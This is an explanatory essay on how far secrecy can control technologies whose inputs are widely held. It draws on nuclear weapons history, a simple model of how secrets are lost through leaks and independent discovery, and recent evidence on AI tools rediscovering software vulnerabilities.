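# Whether secrecy can control a technology whose inputs are widely spread

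## What secrecy regimes hide, and what a technology's inputs are

For most of a century, governments have tried to control dangerous technologies by keeping knowledge of them secret. They have done this most famously with nuclear weapons, but also with cryptography, satellite photography and making DNA to order, and the idea has now come up for artificial intelligence (AI). Secrecy withholds only knowledge, though, and a technology also needs other inputs. How much control secrecy gives depends on what those inputs are and how many people already have them.

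The atomic bomb of 1945 needed both secret knowledge and rare material, and most of the money went on the material. The Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the bomb, cost about $1.89 billion in the dollars of the day, of which $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of the uranium enrichment plants, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) writes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent of the money went on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) and 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. He points out that physicists all over the world understood chain reactions before Hiroshima. Germany's scientists were not far behind in theory, but Germany never came close to a bomb because it never built the industry needed to make one.

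Inventing a new cipher, a method of scrambling messages, takes only a person who can do the mathematics. Anyone who reads the description can then run it on an ordinary computer, so governments can't control it by rationing raw materials or monitoring factories.

### Withholding knowledge and withholding things

A secrecy regime is the set of laws, clearances and habits by which a state or company withholds knowledge of a technology. In *Loose Talk*, the historian of science Steven Shapin (2021) describes a secret as something that certain people know and "certain others are intended not to know". *Toward a Taxonomy*, a US National Security Agency paper, adds that the mere existence of something can be secret.

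Governments often combine secrecy with a separate policy of denying people materials or equipment. Arvin Quist, whose work is the standard guide to US classification, distinguishes three layers that can be protected in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*: the science, the technical information that applies it, and the industrial skills and materials that turn the information into a product. Secrecy is the only way to protect the science and one way to protect the technical information. To protect skills and materials, a government needs other tools, such as export controls.

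In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy, favoured controlling uranium and thorium and letting the knowledge become general. Wellerstein, whom Shapin quotes, explains that facts and plans are easy to send and conceal, while thousands of tons of ore and the plants that process it are neither. The proposal failed in the mistrust of the early Cold War, and Congress built that year's Atomic Energy Act around guarding knowledge instead. The United States has since controlled both materials and knowledge, so it is hard to say what each policy prevented. Wellerstein gives more credit to diplomacy, treaties and export controls on hard-to-make components than to secrecy, and he doubts that ending all the secrecy tomorrow would make the world measurably more dangerous. That is a historian's judgement, and no one can test it against a Cold War without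 classification.

### What a secret can hide

The most basic secret about a technology is that it is possible at all. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, called this the one secret of the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept, and said the country gave it away without hesitation. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" there. The figure is rhetorical, but knowing that an answer exists does help. Before 1945 many physicists, Allied and German, thought that a bomb was impossible or too expensive to attempt in wartime, and Hiroshima settled the question. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, thought that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery of this kind secret, and gave hypersonic flight as a second example.

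The principle is the fact of nature or central idea that makes the technology work. For the atomic bomb, this includes the critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that sustains a chain reaction. A design is one way of using a principle. Several designs usually work, so an outsider need not find the same one. In practice, it can be hard to tell a principle from a design. The Teller-Ulam design for the hydrogen bomb was closely guarded engineering, yet Wellerstein remarks that someone could have revealed it on the back of a napkin.

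Practical know-how is harder to give away, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and not from documents. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that the biggest class of American secrets was the skill of the country's workers and managers, and that no other nation would acquire it quickly. Wiener found this belief "touching". Much of the project's know-how had come from Bohr, a Dane, Fermi, an Italian, and Szilard, a Hungarian, and he expected competent scientists anywhere to need only a few years to acquire it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but this does not settle the dispute, because Soviet scientists also had design information from the spy Klaus Fuchs.

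A secret can also be an object, such as a file or a photograph. Whoever copies it has all of it, and copying takes no skill. A rival cannot work out the object's exact contents by reasoning, but it can often make an equivalent. For example, it can take photographs with its own satellite, or train its own AI model if it cannot steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Last, a secret can be a decision, such as the date of an invasion.

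The classification literature divides secrets by whether an outsider could discover them unaided. Quist uses "subjective secrets" for facts that a government creates by its own decisions, and "objective secrets" for facts that others can discover. The physicist Louis Ridenour, on whose work Quist builds, explained the difference to a Senate committee in February 1946. If he thought of a number, he said, nobody could learn it unless he told them, but if he kept the critical mass of uranium-235 to himself, he would only be telling others to "find it out for yourself, without my help".

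The two kinds of secret fail in different ways. An invasion date is short and any thief can understand it, but it needs protection only until the invasion begins, and planners who learn of a theft can change it. A scientific secret usually fills long reports that only specialists can follow, which makes it harder to steal, and it may last for years. But nobody can change the critical mass after a leak or stop a foreign laboratory from measuring it. Quist classes designs as objective secrets, although engineers can improve them. American trade secret law draws much the same line. It protects the formula for a drink but not the launch date of a new product, perhaps because a firm can guard a date for a few weeks without the law's help.

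Files do not fit this scheme well. The exact contents of a photograph or a set of model weights are as arbitrary to an outsider as an invasion date, but they stay useful for far longer, and their owner cannot change a stolen copy.

### Inputs and concentration

An input is anything that people need to build or use a technology: knowledge, people, materials, equipment, data or money. Concentration is how few independent holders control the supply of an input. A simple way to measure it is to count the independent holders who would have to refuse an outsider to stop them. If only one firm can make a machine, the number is one. If forty universities teach a method, the number is forty, but if the outsider can work out the method alone, no number of refusals is enough. A choke point is an input so concentrated that its few holders can deny it to everyone else.

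A technology needs all its inputs, so an outsider who can't get one of them is stopped. If *h* is the number of independent holders of an input, the fewest refusals that can stop an outsider is the smallest *h* among the inputs. Thousands of people may know the physics of the bomb, but if one state makes all the enriched uranium, that state can stop an outsider by refusing to supply it.

Counting a technology's inputs is harder when there is more than one way to make it. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium by three methods at Oak Ridge and made plutonium at Hanford, so an outsider who lacked one method could try another. To stop that outsider, those who hold the technology must block every method or find an input that all the methods share. All four methods started with uranium, so a policy that controls ore has the advantage of restricting all of them.

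Two firms under the same export law are not independent, because one government can make both refuse, so they count as one holder. Allies also count as one for as long as their agreement lasts. Quist's *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?* records such an agreement from 1960, when the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany informally agreed to control information about the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium.

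American officials have used versions of this count for decades. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, tests for "foreign availability", meaning whether a buyer can get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The test ordinarily excludes items that a buyer can get only under licence from a government that cooperates with American controls. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) applied similar reasoning to university research. It opposed any restriction unless the technology was moving quickly from science to application, had military uses or involved dual-use production techniques, and would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term advantage. Even then, the United States had to be the only source, or the other possible sources had to be friendly countries with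 equally secure controls.

The count leaves out how much effort it takes to obtain each input. Many inputs are neither freely available nor out of reach, and an outsider without a supplier may just have to spend more to get them. For knowledge, Quist suggests a rough threshold that a fact is usually not worth classifying if an adversary could obtain it with about a person-year of work or less.

### The instruments

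Governments and companies withhold knowledge by six main means, some of which also reach materials and equipment.

- Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosing it. Executive Order 13526, which Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints, confines it in the United States to information that the government owns, produces or controls, though the Atomic Energy Act reaches further.
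- A secrecy order forbids an inventor to publish or disclose a patent application and holds up the patent; FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a tally by the Federation of American Scientists, shows 6,471 in effect in the United States in September 2024.
- An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods or technical data abroad, and the requirement can extend to what a researcher tells a foreign colleague.
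- Prepublication review is the submission of research to an authority before publication. The National Academies panel proposed a mild form, in which the funding agency had 60 days to ask for changes and the university kept the right to publish.
- Voluntary restraint is a decision by researchers themselves to hold results back.
- Company confidentiality rests on contracts, limits on access and trade secret law, which punishes theft but leaves a rival free to discover the same thing.

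### Three meanings of "works"

People who argue over whether secrecy works often have different results in mind.

One standard is that the secret stays secret for good. The Defense Science Board thought the record poor by that standard. It guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. The panel admitted that these were guesses, and its members included the physicist Edward Teller, a long-standing opponent of secrecy. Some secrets have lasted much longer. Quist, in *Introduction to Classification*, notes that the Allies' wartime breaking of German codes stayed hidden until 1974, about 34 years after the first success. He also mentions Venona, the US Army's reading of coded Soviet messages, which the American public learned of only around 1995, some 45 years after Soviet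 intelligence did.

A second meaning is delay for long enough to matter. If a country keeps improving its weapons while a rival catches up with the old ones, a few years' lead is worth having even though every secret eventually gets out. Early research on nuclear fission is a clear example. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, American scientists chose to start withholding papers in 1940, before any law required it. One paper showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The American paper might have corrected their error, though it is unclear how much that would have advanced a programme that lacked an industrial base.

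Secrecy also delays the side that keeps the secret. Wiener described an equation that came up in three separate military projects during the war. Because secrecy kept the projects apart, researchers in effect had to solve it three times, which lost them six months to a year and probably more. The advantage gained from secrecy is therefore the time a rival loses minus the time the secret's owners lose. The Defense Science Board believed that the United States had extended its lead in microwave electronics and computers after the government released its wartime research in 1946.

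The third meaning is that secrecy makes the technology harder for weaker actors to obtain, even if a strong state still obtains it. In 1970, with the Soviet Union in mind, the board granted that secrecy does this but thought it had little value, because the barriers mainly held back "restrained friends" and "incompetents", who posed no serious threat. Quist, revising his account after the attacks of September 2001, thought the United States should go on protecting even obsolete nuclear weapons technology, because a terrorist group could achieve its aims with a crude bomb that had to be carried by truck. The disagreement is about how much harm an old version of the technology can do. A thirty-year-old fighter design is little help against a modern air force, so its secrets lose their value as better aircraft appear, but a crude nuclear weapon can still destroy a city.

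## How secrets get out: leaks, independent discovery and use

If secrecy mostly gains time, its value depends on how long a secret lasts. A secret can get out in three ways. Someone who holds it can leak it through spying, publication or carelessness. An outsider can discover it independently. The holders can also reveal it by using the technology, since a weapons test, a product on sale or an answer to a customer's query shows outsiders something about how it works.

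### A survival formula

A simple formula covers leaks and discovery. Suppose that *k* insiders know the secret and each leaks it at a rate of *p* a year. Outside, *n* teams work on the same problem, and each discovers the answer at a rate of *r* a year. If everyone acts independently and the rates stay constant, the chance that the secret survives *t* years is

exp(−(*kp* + *nr*)*t*)

Here *kp* is the expected number of leaks per year and *nr* is the expected number of independent discoveries per year. The formula adds them because a single leak or discovery ends the secret.

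Suppose a secret has 200 insiders, who each leak it at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, and two outside teams, which each discover it at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Leaks and discoveries each contribute 0.2 a year, for a total rate of 0.4. The secret then has a 67 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 14 per cent chance of lasting five. With 20 outside teams the total rate rises to 2.2, of which discovery contributes 2.0. The table shows both cases, with and without better security that halves the leak rate.

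| Outside teams | Leak rate per insider | Total rate per year | Chance of surviving one year | Median life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 67% | 21 months |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 74% | 28 months |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 11% | 4 months |
| 20 | 0.05% | 2.1 | 12% | 4 months |

Halving the leaks adds seven percentage points against two teams and one point against twenty. Once outside discovery dominates, guarding insiders helps very little.

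The formula assumes a fixed number of independent teams. In practice, teams that read the same papers and use the same methods, as rival AI companies often do, tend to succeed or fail together. If the twenty teams were so closely linked that they acted as one, the secret's chance of surviving a year would be 74 per cent instead of 11. The number of teams can also grow. If it climbs steadily from two to twenty over five years, the secret's chance of surviving all five is well under 1 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if it stays at two. News that a technology is possible, as after Hiroshima, can bring in the new teams all at once and raise each team's rate of discovery.

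### How often insiders leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated *p*, the chance that a person who knows a secret will expose it in a given year, from three secrets that people inside American agencies exposed. For each he took the largest number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, might have been known to 30,000 people and stayed secret for six years, which gives about 4 leaks per million people a year. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate, from 6,700 people and 25 years. Misleading forensic work at the FBI gives 245 per million, from 500 people and six years.

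If the risk of exposure over ten years is to stay under 5 per cent, a secret can have at most 1,257 insiders at the lowest of these rates and 21 at the highest.

The headcounts are the weakest part of Grimes's estimates. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that 30,000 is the NSA's entire workforce and that hundreds or even tens of people may have known about PRISM. If fewer people knew, each must have been more likely to leak. With 120 insiders, Grimes's method gives each a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking per year, the figure in the worked example and four times his highest estimate. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts to get a lower bound on that chance.

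Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did, so the sample may overstate how often people leak. Grimes admits the problem but thinks his inflated headcounts more than make up for it. Hagen also doubts that the cases are comparable. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their results in medical journals, so there was much less to leak.

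There may be no single rate at which people leak secrets. *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, which follows the philosopher Charles Pigden, ties the chance that someone defects to the penalties and rewards for doing so. An engineer who can take an idea to a better-paid job faces very different incentives from a soldier who would go to prison. Grimes's cases also measure exposure to the public. A spy such as Klaus Fuchs passes a secret to one government and hopes that nobody else hears of it, so a count of public scandals misses the leaks that matter most in weapons work.

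Grimes also modelled secrets whose insiders die off, but in his curves the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip, pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces the final year's rate with the sum of the rates over all the years. Summing the rates is also the right way to handle a growing number of outside teams. His results for a constant number of insiders stand.

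### How often outsiders find the same thing

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, and later Robert Merton, collected inventions that two or more people had made independently. British government mathematicians and American academics later invented public-key cryptography independently of each other. Such lists show that independent discovery is not unusual, but they can't be used to estimate *r* because they leave out the teams that tried and failed.

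There are better numbers for software flaws, since records often show who found each flaw and when. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the American research institute RAND, examines 207 exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a computer. These exploits relied on zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. A private research group, which RAND treated as a stand-in for a government's hackers, held them between 2002 and 2016. RAND checked which flaws had since become public. Others found and disclosed 0.87 per cent of the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.7 per cent in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

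The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. If the loss rate were constant, as the survival formula assumes, a quarter of them would have been public after 2.0 years and a quarter still secret after 9.6. RAND found 1.5 and 9.5 years. A constant rate therefore fits the long-lived flaws well but predicts too few early losses.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found much more overlap. They examined more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. Andy Ozment had earlier found a rate of just under 8 per cent in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

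Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* gave the study's first estimate: 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities were rediscovered within a year. The team then removed many of Chrome's duplicate reports after finding that they came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice.

The two studies differ partly because they looked at different searchers. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to the makers, often for a reward, by people who tend to search the same popular products at the same time. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. RAND compared one group's private stock with what the public later learned. It could not see what other private groups held, so it would have counted a flaw as undiscovered by others even if a rival government had found it and kept quiet. Ablon warns that the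 RAND results apply only to similar collections.

The blogger hboeck accepts RAND's seven-year lifetime for these 207 flaws but thinks the 5.7 per cent figure rests on a dubious assumption. He adds that a company may share such data only when it likes the results. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, from the exploit seller Exodus, put the average lifetime closer to one year, with a maximum of three. He was speaking from experience and gave no dataset.

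There is little besides opinion on how long government secrets in general last. In 1970 the Defense Science Board guessed an average of five years, but thought secrecy should not be relied on for more than one. The two figures are consistent. If secrets last five years on average and are lost at a constant rate, 18 per cent are gone within the first year, which is too many for anything vital. The panel was gloomier in its summary, where it thought that secrets were unlikely to last five years and might well last only one. It noted that neither Britain nor China took long to develop hydrogen weapons, despite the elaborate secrecy of both superpowers. Quist's survey, which FAS hosts, also quotes the military writer Hanson Baldwin's view that "no military secrets can long be kept".

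### Flaws found with AI

AI has increased the number of outside teams finding software flaws. Willy Tarreau, who sees the security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most were correct. He said that two people now found the same flaw every day, which had never happened before. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as greg k-h (2026), wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. These are maintainers' impressions, and they cover only the flaws that people choose to report, but the change is too large to be explained by faulty memory.

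Evidence from controlled tests is more mixed. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security vendor Echo ran three AI models on the same versions of three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential flaws remained. One was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models each, and the other 100 were found by one model each.

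David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three public models the exact files containing six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, a powerful AI model from Anthropic. Each model made three attempts per flaw, and only six of the 54 attempts succeeded. The result probably understates what AI can do now, because the tools improve quickly and one of the models, which the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7, has an identifier dated May 2025. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a test of eight AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

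The same test shows that AI agents can find largely the same flaws. The four best agents each found about three in four of the flaws that known code changes had introduced. If their findings had been independent, any three of them together would have found more than 98 per cent, but the top three found about 90 per cent. All eight agents missed the same 23 flaws, far more than independent errors would predict. Rivals using similar agents are therefore likely to find the flaws that a leading agent finds, and the flaws it misses are more likely to stay hidden from everyone.

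Echo's small overlap is compatible with the kernel's daily duplicates. Echo's models each searched a large body of code and found a small sample of its flaws. The reviewing agents had far fewer places to look because they read only a particular change. A great many people are searching the kernel, and if one search has a 1 per cent chance of finding a given flaw, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 independent searches will find it.

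### Loss through use

Using a secret adds a third term to the formula. If the holders use it *m* times a year and each use reveals it with probability *u*, the total rate becomes *kp* + *nr* + *mu*. Holders have more control over this term than over the other two because they can stop using the secret, but then they get no benefit from it.

How much one use reveals varies a great deal. An attacker who breaks into a computer through an unknown flaw may leave traces that let the victim work out the flaw. Herr and colleagues report that one of the five serious flaws in the stolen NSA hacking tools published by a group called the Shadow Brokers had already turned up in someone else's attacks, though they caution against estimating a rate from so few cases. Releasing a fix can also reveal a flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. A commercial product goes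 to thousands of buyers, any of whom can take it apart.

The Defense Science Board thought secrecy was most valuable while a system was in development. After deployment, too many people would know the details for tight control to be realistic, so it advised officials to reduce or cancel classification then, except for information about the system's weaknesses.

### When delay is worth having

That exception shows that delay is valuable in itself when the holders of a secret can build a defence and get it to the people at risk before the secret is out. The board thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses, particularly until the remedies were complete, but added that the restriction must not keep people from recognising the problem or fixing it.

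Software developers do this with embargoes, keeping a reported flaw secret while they write a fix. Suppose a fix takes 90 days. In the two-team example, the secret has a 91 per cent chance of lasting until the fix is ready. With twenty teams, the chance is 58 per cent. When many outsiders are searching, faster repair helps the defender far more than tighter secrecy. Halving the leak rate raises the 58 per cent chance only to 60, while finishing the fix in one week raises it to 96.

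A government that keeps a flaw secret for its own spying gains access to its targets, but everyone who runs the software stays exposed in the meantime. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* asks how long the first finder has before the risk of rediscovery becomes intolerable. (The VEP is the US process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw.) Based on RAND's numbers, it could be years, but it could be days if rivals find the same flaws as often as the kernel's reporters now do. Ablon notes that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too much if the flaw is dangerous enough.

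Some developers have already concluded that embargoes on AI-found flaws are mostly not worth keeping. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said duplicate reports had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable," according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. New kernel rules direct people to report AI-found flaws publicly. Maintainers reason that secrecy gains little when several people can find the same flaw with common tools, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026). They still accept private reports of serious flaws that attackers could easily exploit.

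Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, thinks confidentiality now matters much less for software flaws in general, because attackers can ask their own AI model to find them (*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, 2026). In Valsorda's view, the scarce resource is the work of sorting real flaws from false ones, and attackers probably face the same bottleneck. If so, defenders still have some time because of the attackers' backlog, but no longer because of secrecy.

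Coordination is harder when several organisations must fix a flaw together. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares an October 2026 case involving PHP, a programming language behind many websites, with Dan Kaminsky's discovery of a flaw in the internet's address system. She expects many more such cases as people use AI to audit the same foundational code. Each extra organisation adds insiders who might leak the flaw and usually lengthens the wait for a fix, while more outsiders are looking for flaws in the same code.

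## Nuclear weapons: known designs and scarce material

According to Quist, Congress controls knowledge of nuclear weapons more strictly than it has ever controlled any other technical knowledge. Outsiders still stole or worked out the design of a basic bomb. The main reasons few states have nuclear weapons are that the material is hard to make and that many governments that could make it have chosen not to build a bomb.

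### From self-censorship to the born-secret rule

Physicists made the first attempts to keep nuclear research secret. In February 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Researchers would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but would ask the editors to hold them back. Most American and British researchers were willing. The plan failed that year because Szilard's group had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and some Americans saw no need for secrecy.

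The government's uranium committee had no interest in controlling information either, and in April 1940 an admiral who sat in on a meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Some had already started. They held back the graphite measurement that might have corrected the Germans' error and a paper by the Princeton physicist Louis Turner that pointed to plutonium as a material for bombs. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that read fission papers before publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers.

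Self-censorship was incomplete, and outsiders could notice it. Shortly after Turner withheld his paper, the *Physical Review* published a report from Berkeley that contained a clue to the same idea, and Britain protested through its embassy. A Russian physicist saw that American journals had almost stopped printing articles on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

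The Manhattan Project also used compartmentalisation, the rule that people learn only what their own job requires. Groves became famous for enforcing it, but the civilian scientists who ran wartime research had adopted it in 1940, partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The rule slowed the work. Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that, without it, Americans would have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium for a bomb. The British reached that conclusion in 1941 and passed it on. Szilard thought that without the delay the United States would have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test that claim, but Quist also thinks that secrecy by Breit and another official probably delayed the American effort significantly.

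Much of the secrecy was aimed at Americans. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein explains that the project's managers feared Congress more than spies, because Congress could cut off the money. Stalin learned of the bomb before Vice President Harry Truman did. The secrecy worked less well on physicists outside the project. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, said in 1945 that he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what his laboratory was doing.

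On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, its account of the project. It did so partly because it thought a democratic public ought to know about such a weapon, and partly because it expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents soon anyway. The report was also meant to protect the information it left out. Groves expected leaks from journalists and tens of thousands of former employees, and the report set the limit of what they could discuss. Its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, wrote much more about basic physics and high-level decisions than about chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Wellerstein argues that this emphasis preserved the technical secrets, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of his book *Restricted Data*.

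A Russian edition of the report came out in late 1946. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who writes that the Soviet project used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of engineers. Groves had concentrated on guarding advanced technical details, while his critics thought even a general outline would save a rival time. Gordin judges that the critics were more right than wrong.

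Congress then had to decide what would stay secret in peacetime. A bill of December 1945 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but the two proved very hard to separate. Early in 1946, while a congressional committee worked on the law, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), the strictest part of the law might never have existed without that leak. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power.

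Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone creates it, whereas an ordinary government document becomes classified only when an official decides it should be. The rule applies even to people who have never worked for the government. A private citizen may lawfully work out a bomb design but may not show it to anyone who lacks a clearance. This makes the Act the closest American precedent for classifying private AI research. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that probably about three people wrote the born-secret clause.

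The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the rule but relaxed the test for releasing information, because President Eisenhower wanted to share reactor technology with American industry and friendly countries. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, had been allowed to declassify only information whose release would not harm national security. The act let it declassify anything that posed no "undue risk". The commission released a great deal, some of which helped other countries towards a bomb more than expected. Concern grew after India's nuclear test in 1974, and in 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrets, restrict some information that the government had already declassified.

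### How the knowledge got out

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theoretical physicist, and Ted Hall, who offered his services to the Soviet Union at 19, were the most important spies in the Manhattan Project. Both spied mainly out of political conviction, so heavy penalties did little to deter them. Fewer than one employee in a thousand spied, but Soviet intelligence received about 10,000 pages of technical material. The Soviet Union copied the American plutonium bomb for its 1949 test. It had received the design from two sources, which helped reassure its scientists that the FBI had not planted a fake.

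Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union differ. The historian David Holloway thinks it saved two or three years, because the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the West. Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check all the stolen data, but he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. They even had to measure their own glues and solder, which differed from the American ones. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but treats his figure as an informed guess.

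Two years could still have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would keep the Americans out.

Spying also undermined control of material. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, but the stolen plutonium design gave the Soviet Union a bomb it could make from the poorer ore it had.

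In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, the second American weapons laboratory, began a project to test whether a country could design a nuclear weapon without spies. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics, were to design a militarily useful weapon from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) notes that the three had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

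The laboratory ran calculations for the physicists on its computers but kept them away from classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's expression could give away an answer. They had a finished design by April 1967. After their last briefing at Livermore, they learned that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive (2025). *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memorandum (Fulton, 1967), described the result as a workable design by three young physicists working part-time for about three years.

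James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, did not think just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory had chosen these from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to draw on. The experiment covered only the design, so they never had to make the plutonium, which the report identified as the main expense. The report estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff.

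The born-secret rule made the three men's own work Restricted Data. Department of Energy reviewers later blacked out even the list of public sources the men had used. Anyone may read those sources, but the list would spare an imitator much of the search.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish an article explaining the secret of the hydrogen bomb, which had seemed better kept than that of the atomic bomb. The physicist Hans Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb had never been secret, but said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect", according to a Federation of American Scientists review of Wellerstein's book. The article's author, Howard Morland, was a journalist and activist with little training in physics. He had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped to invent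 the design. Morland's drawings were accurate enough that the government went to court to stop him.

A federal district court issued a preliminary injunction barring *The Progressive* from publishing the article. Quist knows of no other case in which the government has sued a private party for refusing to comply with the Restricted Data rules. In 1950 *Scientific American* complied without a lawsuit, cutting several sentences from an article by Bethe and destroying 3,000 printed copies. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* once essentially the same information had appeared elsewhere, so no court gave a final ruling on the born-secret rule.

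Wilson asks whether the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress the drawings. To some extent it did, because the lawsuit let any reader infer that Morland's article, until then one amateur's theory, was close to the truth.

### Why so few states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but fewer than a dozen states have ever built a nuclear weapon. The main reason is that the uranium or plutonium is hard to get. Groves told senators in November 1945 that getting it had been harder than building the bomb. For years, making either material took plants too large to hide easily. Gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method the United States relied on after the war, could use hundreds or perhaps thousands of megawatts of electricity.

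The skill to build nuclear weapons may be scarce too. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them. If all design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft. Their article in The Independent describes how badly physicists underestimated the work of building the first bomb. Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

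The historian Michael Dennis gives more cases in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Britain had Fuchs himself and the Soviet Union had his documents, yet both had trouble copying the American bomb. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up its programme. Livermore's designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, and their first two test devices still fizzled. That is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because they were trying new designs and materials.

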